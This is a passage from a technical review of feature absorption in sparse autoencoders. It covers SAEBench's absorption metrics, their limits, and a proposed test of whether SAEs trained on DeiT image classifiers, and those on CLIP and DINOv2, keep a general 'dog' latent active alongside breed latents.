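Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) addressed this in the first release of *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for comparing SAEs. They replaced ablation with projection, which measures how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction along the probe direction. A latent counted as absorbing if its cosine similarity with the probe was at least 0.025 and it supplied at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe.

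When the team inspected tokens by hand, they found many on which the main latent still fired weakly or several latents made up the difference. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption were of these kinds. The version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in *SAEBench* (2025) therefore gives each token a fraction. Let $p$ be the probe direction at length 1. A latent with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$. If $M$ is the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ is the total from other latents with positive contributions, then

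$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

The score applies to tokens that the probe classifies correctly and for which $M$ is smaller than the projection of the original activation. Other correctly classified tokens score 0. The result for an SAE is the average score over all correctly classified tokens.

In the toy run with partial absorption, when parent and child were both at full strength, the parent's latent supplied 0.22 of the parent direction and the child's latent supplied 0.78. The absorption score is 0.78, but the original procedure would count no absorption because the parent's latent still fires.

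The fractional score can be above zero even when the S latent fires on every S word. The published method includes a minimum contribution, a minimum cosine similarity and a limit on the number of absorbing latents, but all three are off by default. Any latent that points slightly towards the probe therefore adds to $A$, and with dozens of latents active, some will do so by chance. This makes the score more useful for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many tokens an SAE absorbs.

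Later papers don't all use the same version of the absorption metric, so their scores may not be comparable. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the thresholds of 0.025 and 40%. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a fractional score that counts at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, and a separate measure of full absorption.

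Karvonen and colleagues applied their score to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Absorption again fell as L0 rose. It increased with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality.

In Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 release, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs, but in the later release, after the team improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. The team attributes the earlier result to a large share of dead latents. A dead latent for "short" can't absorb anything, so a low absorption score can mean that an SAE lacks specific latents rather than that its general ones work well.

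### What the audit of SAEBench covers

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's measures but left out absorption, reasoning that it diagnoses one particular fault rather than measuring general quality. The audit therefore gives no figure for the absorption score's noise or validity.

The closest evidence concerns k-sparse probing, which the absorption score uses to choose the main latents. Chanin ran SAEBench's probing test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With $k = 1$, accuracy averaged 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. On artificial data with known concepts, accuracy with $k = 1$ correlated at 0.70 with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions.

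These results give some reason to trust k-sparse probing to find the right latents. They don't transfer directly, because the audited test uses subjects such as professions and languages, and measures the classifier's accuracy rather than the choice of latents. The artificial data would suit a direct test of the absorption score, because the true directions of its parent and child concepts are known.

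Two other SAEBench measures did badly in the audit. Scores on both could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, although the measures had seemed reasonable enough to include in the suite. This is a reason to run the same checks on the absorption measure.

### Whether spelling is a special case

A language model receives "short" as a single token, without its letters, so it has to learn the spelling indirectly. When the researchers first announced their results, a reader worried that findings about such an unusual skill might not be typical of SAEs elsewhere.

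The researchers replied that the mechanism doesn't depend on letters, only on a common concept occurring together with rarer ones. They therefore expected a latent for nouns to fail to activate on particular nouns. They also pointed to meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE split an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that specific latents can carry general concepts, but not that the general latents fail to activate.

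There are still few direct measurements of absorption for features other than first letters. kubadvorak repeated the test with last letters and found a similar curve, with somewhat higher rates than for first letters at medium and high L0. Last letters are also a spelling feature, so the test of whether a token is capitalised was more informative.

The projection and ablation tests disagreed on capitalisation. The projection test found a single dominant absorbing latent on 12% of 130 candidate tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction and 53% for spelling. The ablation test found none among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B and none among 273 in the larger Gemma-2-9B. The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and the ablation test detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither poor model performance nor a test unable to detect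 absorption explains the zeros.

kubadvorak concludes that the projection method probably over-reports. The evidence for this is thin: it comes from one property and one family of models, and the confidence intervals for the 12% and the 3% slightly overlap. The ablation test also requires one latent to dominate, so it would find nothing if several latents had absorbed capitalisation together. And the projection test here requires a dominant latent too, unlike the 2025 SAEBench score, so the comparison doesn't reveal how far that score is off.

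A drawback of ablation is that it partly measures how well the model does the task. In the same experiments, the absorption measured by ablation rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy on first letters rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection result stayed near 60%. Ablation also needs a model output to score, which DeiT lacks for "dog", while projection needs only a probe.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends the benchmark from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2. The noun families in *HiPACE* are less relevant here than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues classify the first-letter test as a measure of subset skipping, which their boundary doesn't predict.

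### Looking for absorption without labels

All of these methods require someone to name the parent concept and label examples of it. One group of researchers tried to avoid this by searching for pairs of latents that have similar effects on the model but never fire on the same token.

The hypothesis is that the "short" latent and the S latent both write the "starts with S" feature. If a second SAE on a later layer has its own S latent, ablating either latent in the first SAE should change the later S latent's activation.

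The group tried this on Gemma-2-2B with pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs. They ablated latents in the earlier SAE, recorded the changes in the later one, and compared the patterns by cosine similarity. If the method had worked, absorbed pairs would have formed a separate cluster with high similarity. No such cluster appeared, and pairs that looked like absorption had similarities at both ends of the range.

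Some of the pairs it suggested had no apparent connection. Others had never fired together in about a million prompts, but did once the researchers wrote a suitable sentence. Latents for single tokens also cause a problem, because a "Barack" latent and an "Obama" latent would never fire on the same token and could have very similar effects, even though neither has absorbed the other.

In theory, the method also fails when both SAEs have absorbed the same feature in the same way. If both have absorbed "starts with S" into their "short" latents, ablating the first SAE's "short" latent affects only the later SAE's "short" latent, and ablating the first SAE's S latent affects only the later SAE's S latent. The two ablations then have no shared effect for the method to detect.

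Chanin and colleagues suggest another sign of absorption, a mismatch between encoder and decoder directions, which appears in their toy models. They caution that a mismatch can have other causes. Absorption can also occur without a mismatch, as in the TopK example with tied weights.

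## DeiT: a classifier trained only on specific labels

DeiT was trained only on ImageNet's specific labels, so no label identified beagles and pugs as both being dogs. No published study appears to have measured absorption in a DeiT model. But researchers have trained SAEs on DeiT's successor and on similar classifiers for other reasons, and their results help predict what a measurement would find.

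### The models and their training

Touvron and colleagues built DeiT to show that a vision transformer could classify images well after training on ImageNet-1k alone. Earlier vision transformers had needed far larger datasets, such as a private Google dataset of about 300 million images. DeiT comes in three sizes, all with 12 layers.

| Model | Numbers per token | Attention heads | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
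|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 192 | 3 | 5.7 million | 72.2% |
| DeiT-S | 384 | 6 | 22 million | 79.8% |
| DeiT-B | 768 | 12 | 86 million | 81.8% |

Some versions also learn from a second classifier, a convolutional network that had already learned the ImageNet labels. These versions have a distillation token next to the CLS token. Training pushes the CLS token's output towards the true label $y$, and the distillation token's output towards the label $y_t$ that the convolutional network gives the same picture:

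$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(\text{CLS output},\, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CE}(\text{distillation output},\, y_t)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the target label a low probability. The convolutional network outputs one of the same 1,000 labels. It might label a beagle "English foxhound", which carries some information about which breeds look alike, but it can't label it "dog".

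Touvron and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the class and distillation tokens rises from 0.06 at the start to 0.93 by the last layer. A distilled DeiT therefore has two similar summaries of each image, and a "dog" latent could fail to activate on some dog images for one token but not the other. A DeiT without distillation is simpler to study first.

*DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) introduced a new training recipe that is fully supervised and uses no second classifier. Some DeiT III models train first on ImageNet-21k, a larger set with about 21,000 categories. One of those categories is "dog", so these models are a poor choice for studying what happens when a network is trained only on breed labels.

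### Why absorption seems likely in DeiT

How DeiT learns suggests that its SAEs will show absorption. ImageNet-1k has 118 dog breeds, nearly an eighth of its labels, and DeiT couldn't reach its accuracy without separating them. Its activations must therefore contain strong breed directions, which a wide enough SAE can turn into breed latents. CLIP isn't trained on a list of breeds, and the dog latents in hugofry's SAE on CLIP mixed many breeds.

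It's less certain that DeiT has a "dog" direction for those latents to absorb. Dogs share muzzles, ears and fur, so a direction common to all breeds would help the classifier tell any of them from a toaster. But it could in principle keep its classes equally far apart, with beagles no closer to pugs than to toasters. DeiT-B can't do this exactly, because a thousand equidistant points need 999 dimensions and it has only 768. It could come close, though, because several hundred dimensions have room for thousands of directions that overlap only slightly.

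If there is a "dog" direction, absorption reduces the L1 penalty even where the dog component is weak. When the dog and breed components are orthogonal, with strengths $a$ and $b$, absorption lowers the penalty from $a + b$ to $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, the penalty falls by 0.18, which is 90% of what the "dog" latent would have added.

Because ImageNet labels dogs by breed, the amount of absorption would depend on the SAE's width. A narrow SAE would have few breed latents, so its "dog" latent would still fire on most dogs. A very wide one might have a latent for every breed, and its "dog" latent might then never fire. At widths in between, the "dog" latent would fire only on breeds without their own latent.

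### SAEs trained on DeiT III

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on the patch tokens of three DeiT III models. The photographs came from ImageNet-1k, and the SAEs averaged 30 active latents per token.

| DeiT III model | Layer | Latents | L0 on validation images | Variance missing from the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 of 12 | 12,288 | 32.1 | 12.3% |
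| Base | 9 of 12 | 24,576 | 32.3 | 21.5% |
| Large | 18 of 24 | 32,768 | 31.5 | 17.0% |

They wanted to know how much of a picture each latent depends on, since a latent labeled "dog" might respond to a whole dog or only to fur. To test this, they cut two overlapping crops from each picture, shifted by one patch, and compared where a latent fired within the overlap. The pixels there are identical, so a latent that responds to local texture should fire in the same places both times, while one that depends on the wider picture may not.

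Most latents in the base model stayed in place. When Ro and colleagues subtracted the contribution of these latents from the patch tokens, the score of a simple classifier that labels each region of a picture fell from 26.5 to 8.4. Subtracting the contribution of the latents that moved left the score at 26.3.

Latents that move between patches make it hard to test for absorption patch by patch. A "dog" latent might fire on the beagle's ear in one crop and on the lawn in the next. A test that checked only the ear would record a miss in the second crop, even though no "beagle" latent had absorbed the "dog" feature. The base model's reconstructions also lose a fifth of the variance, so some of the "dog" direction may have been lost instead of moving to another latent.

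In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) also trained SAEs on DeiT III, to find latents that respond to edges at particular angles. Each SAE had 2,048 latents and an L1 penalty, and was trained on 256 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten very different ImageNet classes. The only dogs in Imagenette are English springers, so "dog" and "English springer" describe the same pictures and an SAE can't learn separate latents for them. We therefore can't use these SAEs to study absorption among breeds.

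One of their results is still useful for designing a test. A linear probe could read the angle of a pattern almost perfectly at every layer of every model, even in deep layers where angle no longer had much influence on which pictures the model represented as similar. Similarly, a probe might find "dog" in a DeiT layer where the concept explains too little of the activation for the SAE to have a latent for it.

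### A network the size of DeiT-Ti

Järve and colleagues trained a network with the dimensions of DeiT-Ti but 12 attention heads instead of 3. It reached 72.55% accuracy on ImageNet. They trained SAEs on its CLS token at many points during the network's training, which shows when specific and general latents appear. The counts below pool several SAEs.

| Training epoch | Class-specific latents | Superclass latents | Other |
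|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 |

From epoch 100 onwards, there was about one superclass latent for every 11 or 12 class-specific ones, so the specific latents evidently didn't multiply at the expense of the general ones. But that isn't evidence against absorption. Suppose five breeds of hound share a parent in WordNet and a "hound" latent doesn't fire on beagles. It still fires on the other four breeds, so the sorting rule counts it as a superclass latent.

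The SAEs were also narrow, each with 960 latents for 1,000 classes. Järve and colleagues suggest this is why latents in the deeper layers tended to fire across many labels. With so few latents, hedging is at least as likely as absorption.

The rule for dead latents also mislabels latents that fire on only one class. A latent counts as alive only if it fires on more than 50 of the 50,000 validation pictures (0.1%), and each class has exactly 50 pictures. A latent that fired on every beagle and nothing else would therefore count as dead.

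### Other supervised classifiers

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) studied two Imagenette classifiers, a convolutional network and a ViT-B/16 with the same dimensions as DeiT-B. In the convolutional network, one latent dominated each class, and the SAE on the ViT's final CLS token was similarly sparse. Flovik then edited the classifiers by shrinking the output weights that align with a latent's decoder direction. Doing this for the "church" latent cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. Suppressing a class worked about as precisely in the ViT.

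This is good evidence that supervised classifiers contain the specific directions that absorption requires. It isn't evidence for the general ones, because ten unrelated classes have no parent like "dog". Flovik found more latents shared between classes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, many of them closely related. These shared latents could be parent latents, but they could also represent common backgrounds.

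Two details of *SALVE* limit what it can reveal about gaps. First, Flovik chose each class's latent by its average activation over the class, which can be high even if the latent doesn't fire on a fifth of the pictures. Second, the edits change the classifier's weights, so they affect a direction whether or not its latent fires. Letting latents take negative values, as Flovik does, doesn't protect against absorption. In the two-concept model, the absorbing encoder gives exactly zero for the "dog" latent on a beagle even without a ReLU.

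Some evidence suggests that vision transformers form latents more general than any ImageNet-1k label. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues labelled 200 latents per layer by hand. In their supervised ViT, latents for colors and lines dominated the early layers, and latents for objects dominated the later ones. One of their examples is a latent in layer 5 that fires on the foreheads of many different animals.

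Another example is a first-layer detector for L-shaped corners. It fires when a corner fits inside one patch but not when the same corner is split between patches. The way the network divides the image into patches causes these misses, though someone who looked only at the misses might suspect absorption.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compares how concepts in one layer connect to those in others. It finds more connections between neighbouring layers in an ImageNet-supervised ViT-B/16 than in CLIP or DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), and links this to abstract concepts that develop early. If DeiT is similar, a "dog" latent might be clearest in the middle layers, before the network identifies the breed, and a search of only the last layer could miss it.

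### How far results carry over from other backbones

Absorption results from CLIP or DINOv2 may not hold for DeiT. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five backbones of the same size and scored them on seven measures. The choice of backbone explained over 60% of the variance on five measures and over 90% on three. The SAE's settings mattered more only for reconstruction error. The abstract doesn't mention absorption, and the only backbone it names is the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

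However, a single unusual backbone can account for a large share of the variance. For example, if four backbones scored 0.6 and a fifth scored 0.1, while SAE settings moved every score up or down by 0.05, the backbone would explain 94% of the variance but make no difference among the first four. Something like this may have happened with the measure of spatial structure, since SAEs on the masked autoencoder had no more of it than chance, while those on the other four backbones had a lot.

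Absorption may also depend more on SAE settings than those seven measures do. In kubadvorak's first-letter tests, the absorption rate varied more than tenfold with L0. So even if the two backbones were alike, a rate measured on CLIP would be hard to apply to DeiT unless the SAEs had similar widths and sparsity.

Mohan and colleagues found that the type of training had the strongest influence on how a model represents angles. When they trained simple classifiers on six frozen models, DeiT III had the highest accuracy at naming objects and the lowest at estimating which way surfaces face. The mechanism of absorption should carry over to DeiT, because it requires only a parent feature, a child feature and pressure towards sparsity, but the size of the effect has to be measured in DeiT itself.

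Gohil and colleagues also found that, across backbones, reconstruction error was a poor guide to how well an SAE preserved performance on other tasks. Having latents that responded to more consistent sets of images didn't predict better fine-grained classification either, which includes telling dog breeds apart. When choosing an SAE for a DeiT study, low error and consistent example images would therefore not be good reasons to trust its "dog" latent.

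### A test for DeiT

The first-letter method needs only a few changes to work on dogs:

1. Run ImageNet photographs through an undistilled DeiT and record the CLS token after several layers. Train an SAE on each layer, wide enough to have latents for many breeds.
2. Train probes to separate dogs from everything else, including wolves, foxes and cats. Train one probe for each breed, leaving that breed out.
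3. Find the main "dog" latents by k-sparse probing.
4. Take the validation photographs of each breed that its probe recognises as dogs, and count those on which all the main latents are silent.
5. For each of these misses, calculate how much every active latent contributes along the probe direction.

Leaving out a breed in step 2 guards against a false result that DeiT makes especially likely. Suppose DeiT had no "dog" direction, only a separate direction $e_i$ for each breed, all at right angles. A probe could still pick out dogs by pointing slightly towards every breed:

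$$p = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_{118}}{\sqrt{118}}$$

Every breed latent would then have a small component along the probe direction, and the test would find absorption everywhere, even though there would be no "dog" direction to absorb. In that case, a probe trained without beagles would have no component along the beagle direction, so it wouldn't recognise beagles and step 4 would exclude them. If the breeds do share a direction $g$, and each breed's direction is $g + s_i$, the average of the other 117 breeds has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with $g$, so a probe along that average would recognise beagles easily.

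Step 3 can keep Chanin and colleagues' F1 threshold of 0.03 for adding a main latent. One breed is less than 1% of all dogs, so a "beagle" latent would raise the score by only about 0.005 and would not be added. The rule fails if the SAE has split "dog" completely into breeds. The best single latent would then be a breed latent with an F1 score of about 0.017, and the test would count nearly every dog of another breed as a miss. Continuing makes sense only if the main latents fire on at least half of all dogs.

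For step 5, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* defines full absorption strictly. The definition keeps SAEBench's original thresholds (40% of the projection and a cosine similarity of 0.025) and also requires every main latent to be below $10^{-8}$. The cosine threshold is too low for DeiT because chance similarities are larger in spaces with fewer dimensions.

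| Model | Random directions above 0.025 | Cosine that 1% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 36% | 0.17 |
| DeiT-S | 31% | 0.12 |
| DeiT-B | 24% | 0.08 |

In DeiT-Ti, about one random direction in twenty would have a cosine similarity at least as high as the "short" latent's 0.12. The projections should also be measured after subtracting the SAE's decoder bias, because otherwise the average activation will contribute to the "dog" projection.

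The results might look like this. All the counts are invented, with 50 validation photographs per breed.

| Breed | Probe recognises a dog | Main latents silent | Breed latent supplies "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 49 | 45 | 43 |
| Pug | 48 | 40 | 2 |
| Border terrier | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| Komondor | 30 | 4 | 1 |

Beagles are a clear case of absorption, with a rate of 43/49 (88%). The main latents also fail to activate on most pugs, but no pug latent compensates, so the SAE has either lost the "dog" direction there or spread it over several latents. The fractional score from Karvonen and colleagues would help distinguish these two possibilities. Border terriers present no problem. Komondors have long corded coats that look like mops, and the probe fails on 20 of their images, so DeiT itself may not represent those images as dogs. The combined rate for the four breeds is 46/174 (26%), which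 is not representative of any single breed.

Several controls would make such a result more convincing. One is to train the same probe on 118 randomly chosen classes. If they are as easy to separate from the rest as the 118 dog breeds are, a successful "dog" probe is weak evidence that DeiT represents dogs as a category. The leave-one-out version should fail on the random group, because the held-out class has nothing in common with the others.

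Dogs also tend to appear on grass and sofas, so a "lawn" latent could contribute along the probe direction. A latent should count as absorbing only if it fires mainly on the breed in question.

In a TopK SAE, the "dog" latent may have a positive score but stay off because that score is not among the $k$ highest. This can happen with or without absorption, and switching the latent back on at that score distinguishes the two cases. If the "beagle" latent already writes $g + s$, which is absorption, adding the "dog" latent writes $g$ twice and the reconstruction error rises. If the "beagle" latent writes only $s$ and a latent for the lawn took the "dog" latent's place in the top $k$, adding the "dog" latent supplies the missing $g$ and the error falls.

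Chance in training is harder to rule out, since an SAE with a different random start might skip pugs instead of beagles. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a design that could help control for this. It keeps each vision encoder fixed and trains five SAEs from different seeds in every setting, along with comparison SAEs that have random decoders. It also notes that its error bars describe variation among latents of the same trained SAEs. Error bars over beagle photographs would likewise not show variation between seeds, so a DeiT study should report each seed separately. If all five SAEs skip beagles, the cause is probably in DeiT or in the pictures. If each skips different breeds, absorption may be just as common, but nobody could predict which breeds it would affect.

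DeiT has no output for "dog", but its outputs for the breeds allow a causal test of whether a "beagle" latent also encodes "dog". A researcher can set the latent to zero on a beagle photograph, keep the SAE's reconstruction error, and measure how the output probabilities change. If the latent encodes only what distinguishes beagles from other dogs, probability should shift from "beagle" to other breeds, such as foxhounds and bassets. If it also encodes "dog", much of that probability should shift to classes that aren't dogs.

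None of this would establish that breed-only labels are the cause. That requires a comparison with a similar network that learned "dog" as a label, and Järve and colleagues have already trained one. Its training set, Mixed 10, sorts a subset of ImageNet into ten broad categories, including dogs. The comparison would be imperfect because Mixed 10 has only about 77,000 training pictures, while ImageNet has 1.28 million. Retraining the same network on the full ImageNet set, with the 118 breeds merged into one class, would remove that difference.

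## General and specific animal latents in CLIP and DINOv2

Absorption can occur only when an SAE has both a general latent and a specific one. SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 give some idea of how often both appear. Unlike DeiT, neither backbone was trained on ImageNet's breed labels, though CLIP's training captions might mention a beagle or just a dog.

### Mixed breeds in CLIP

In 2024, Hugo Fry trained one of the first SAEs on a vision transformer, using the CLS token from a late layer of CLIP, ImageNet photographs and an L1 penalty. The SAE had about 65,000 latents, of which an average of 26 were active per image, and its reconstructions kept 86% of the variance. Some latents were surprisingly abstract, such as one for taxidermy and one for the First World War. The dog latents, however, mixed many breeds, which Fry measured with label entropy.

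Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, use the same measure for an SAE on CLIP's patch tokens and give the formula. Take the images that activate a latent most strongly, and let $A_c$ be the latent's total activation on those with label $c$. Then

$$p_c = \frac{A_c}{\sum_{c'} A_{c'}} \qquad\qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

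The entropy is 0 if the top 16 images are all beagles, and $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ if they show 16 different breeds at equal strength. Sixteen unrelated objects would also give 2.77, so Lim and colleagues add a second measure, the standard deviation of the labels. ImageNet numbers its dog breeds consecutively, so a latent that fires evenly on all 118 has a standard deviation of about 34, compared with 289 for one that fires evenly on all 1,000 classes.

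A latent that fires on beagles, pugs and terriers alike is not a sign of absorption, because it still fires on all of them. If the SAE has no "beagle" latent, there is also no specific latent that could have taken over from the general one. The SAE has learned a general dog feature but not separate features for each breed.

Fry's tentative explanation was that CLIP, which learned from a much broader range of images, represents the breeds very similarly. The two-concept model makes this plausible. Let the dog component have strength $a$, the breed component strength $b$, and the L1 penalty weight $\lambda$. If an absorbing "beagle" latent replaces the "dog" latent on a beagle, the loss falls by

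$$b^2\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{a + \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}\right)$$

This gain is positive whenever the "dog" latent would have fired, so even a faint breed signal favours a breed latent. But it is at most $b^2$ per photograph, or 0.01 when $b = 0.1$. Only about one ImageNet photograph in a thousand shows a beagle, so training would do little to produce a beagle latent. DeiT was trained to tell the breeds apart, so its $b$ should be larger.

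Fry's SAE could still contain some absorption. One of its latents appeared to respond to border terriers. If that latent also adds the dog direction to the reconstruction, the general dog latents might not fire on border terriers, and their label entropy would barely change. Labels spread evenly over all 118 breeds have an entropy of 4.77, compared with 4.76 for 117 breeds.

### Placing DINOv2's latents on the WordNet tree

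Label entropy ignores how classes are related. Olson and colleagues used the WordNet tree to take this into account. They trained a ReLU SAE on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model, with 12,288 latents per SAE, and recorded the set of ImageNet classes $C_k$ on which each latent $k$ fires. They then looked for the lowest common hypernym $h_k$, the narrowest WordNet category that contains all of those classes. If $L(h_k)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category, the two scores are

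$$\text{height} = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{\omega \in C_k} \text{dist}(\omega, h_k) \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

where dist counts the steps up the tree from a class to the category. Suppose a latent fires only on beagles and pugs. Their lowest common category is "dog", three steps above "beagle" and one above "pug", so the height is 2. The coverage is 2/118, or 0.017. A latent for a single class always has a coverage of 1, so coverage is informative only for latents that fire on several classes.

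There was almost nothing to find in the early layers, because DINOv2's CLS token carries little information about the image there. At layer 24, most latents fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. An exception was latent 657, which fired on seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, a coverage of 0.119. At layer 36, ninety latents fired on several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1, including latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The paper's discussion section says the early layers match WordNet more closely, but its results point clearly to the later ones.

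In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) counted high-coverage latents across all 40 layers and compared them with two baselines.

| Units | Number examined | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's own neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

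The counts presumably leave out single-class latents. If DINOv2's own neurons had a coverage above 0.99 as often as the SAE's latents do, there would be about 60 such neurons. There are none, so the difference isn't just a result of examining fewer units. This is good evidence that SAEs find general categories that individual neurons don't represent, though only about one in a thousand latents is this general.

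Full coverage is also easier for small categories. ImageNet has only two whale classes, killer whale and grey whale. If a latent had a 95% chance of firing on each class in its category, it would cover both whales 90% of the time but all 118 dog breeds only 0.2% of the time. The "whale" latent is therefore weak evidence about whether a complete "dog" latent exists.

These results also don't show which type of SAE is best at finding general categories. Olson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. But they compared the types only on reconstruction and classification of images unlike the training data. TopK SAEs reconstructed such images well, and the type made little difference to classification. Olson and colleagues also studied a ResNet, a convolutional network that, like DeiT, was trained only on ImageNet, but didn't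 calculate coverage for it.

### A "dog" latent that misses six breeds

Suppose a latent fires on every dog breed except six shaggy ones, including komondors and Old English sheepdogs. Its lowest common category is still "dog", and its coverage is 112/118, or 0.95. At least four faults could produce that score.

| Why the latent is silent on shaggy dogs | What the latent writes | Does the backbone represent them as dogs? | Does the reconstruction contain "dog"? |
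|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | "dog" | Yes | Yes, from latents for shaggy breeds |
| The latent stands for a narrower concept | "dog with visible eyes" | Yes | Perhaps, from other latents |
| The SAE misses them | "dog" | Yes | No, or only weakly |
| The backbone misses them | "dog" | No | No |

Coverage depends only on which classes the latent fires on, and those are the same in all four rows. A low score is also ambiguous. The bird latent at layer 24 is silent on 52 bird classes, which could mean that specific latents took over those birds or that the latent stands for something shared by the seven bird classes it does fire on. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the general and specific latents on the same image, as Grandien and colleagues did.

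High coverage doesn't rule out absorption either. A "dog" latent that activates for every dog class except beagles has a coverage of 117/118, or 0.992, which is above the 0.99 threshold. Olson and colleagues don't specify how many photographs of a class must activate a latent for the class to count. If one is enough, a "dog" latent that fails to activate on 49 of the 50 beagle photographs in the validation set still has a coverage of 1.

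Coverage can also fall when no breeds are missing. If a complete "dog" latent also fires on timber wolves, the lowest common category becomes "canine", which has 130 classes, and coverage is 119/130, or 0.92. If it fires on toasters instead, the category has to include both animals and artefacts, and coverage drops below 0.15. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one stray class can penalise an otherwise coherent latent too heavily, so they read coverage alongside height.

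*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs arranged by biological taxonomy. It measures the depth of each latent's lowest common category in the taxonomy. This depth indicates how general the latent is, but not how much of the category it covers.

The paper's main measure, the monosemanticity score, may even be higher for a latent that misses part of its category. The score averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activate the latent strongly. In a user study, participants chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, and they agreed with the score 79% of the time. But if the average similarity were 0.5 between dogs with the same type of coat and 0.3 between a shaggy dog and a smooth one, a latent that fires equally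 on all 118 breeds would score about 0.48, while one that skips the six shaggy breeds would score 0.50.

### Comparing latents with human annotations

A more direct approach is to start from a labelled concept and check how well any latent matches it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) does this for SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 with 128 to 4,096 latents. The annotated photographs come from CUB, which contains birds with 312 labelled attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object, including dogs and horses.

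For each concept, they looked for the latent with the highest F1 score. They define recall, the share of a concept's images on which the latent fires, but report only F1, which also includes precision. A low score could therefore mean that the latent fails to fire on images of the concept or that it fires on other images.

They also tried small groups of latents, where a group counts as firing if any of its latents fires. The procedure picks the latent that best matches the concept, sets aside the images that latent covers, and then picks another to match the rest. In the main experiments it stops at three latents, or earlier if the F1 score stops improving.

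For the "dog" latent above, the second step would search among the shaggy dogs. If every breed has the same number of photographs and there are no false alarms, the latent starts with a recall of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.97. A single latent for shaggy dogs would raise both to 1. If each of the six breeds had its own latent, the group could add only two of those latents, and recall would reach only 0.97.

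Groups of latents consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did, especially on DINOv2. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents for the bird attributes, about half of the attributes needed more than five. Absorption and ordinary splitting would both produce this pattern, and the procedure can't distinguish them because it doesn't check what the added latents write. It is therefore more useful for finding latents that might have absorbed a concept than for confirming that they did.

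Even the groups scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so the backbones contained information about the concepts that no small group of latents captured. Some failures resembled Fry's mixed breeds. For example, a group matched to orange upperparts also fired on birds with orange underparts, so it responded to the general colour but not the specific location.

Klotz and colleagues tested whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself by using an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as the pattern on a bird's breast or the presence of an umbrella. They checked the edits and kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score is the average change in firing when a concept appears minus the average change when one disappears, so higher is better.

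This test could detect an effect of absorption. If a general latent is already inactive on a shaggy dog, removing the dog from the picture can't turn it off. A group that includes the "shaggy dog" latent would still respond to the removal. Since absorption tends to grow with an SAE's width, single latents should do worse on the test in wider SAEs, while groups should decline less.

Some of the results fit absorption. With JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned firing threshold, single latents did worse on CLIP and the bird images once the SAE had more than 512 latents, but groups did not. With TopK SAEs on DINOv2, single latents also declined sharply and groups only moderately. But with TopK SAEs on CLIP, groups got much worse too. Splitting could also explain the results that fit.

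The annotations aren't enough to test for absorption, because COCO labels dogs but not their breeds, and the bird attributes don't form a tree of general and specific categories. Running the same search on ImageNet, which has labels at both levels, would show which breeds a "dog" latent misses and which latents fire in its place.

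## SAE designs meant to keep the general latent active, and their test on images

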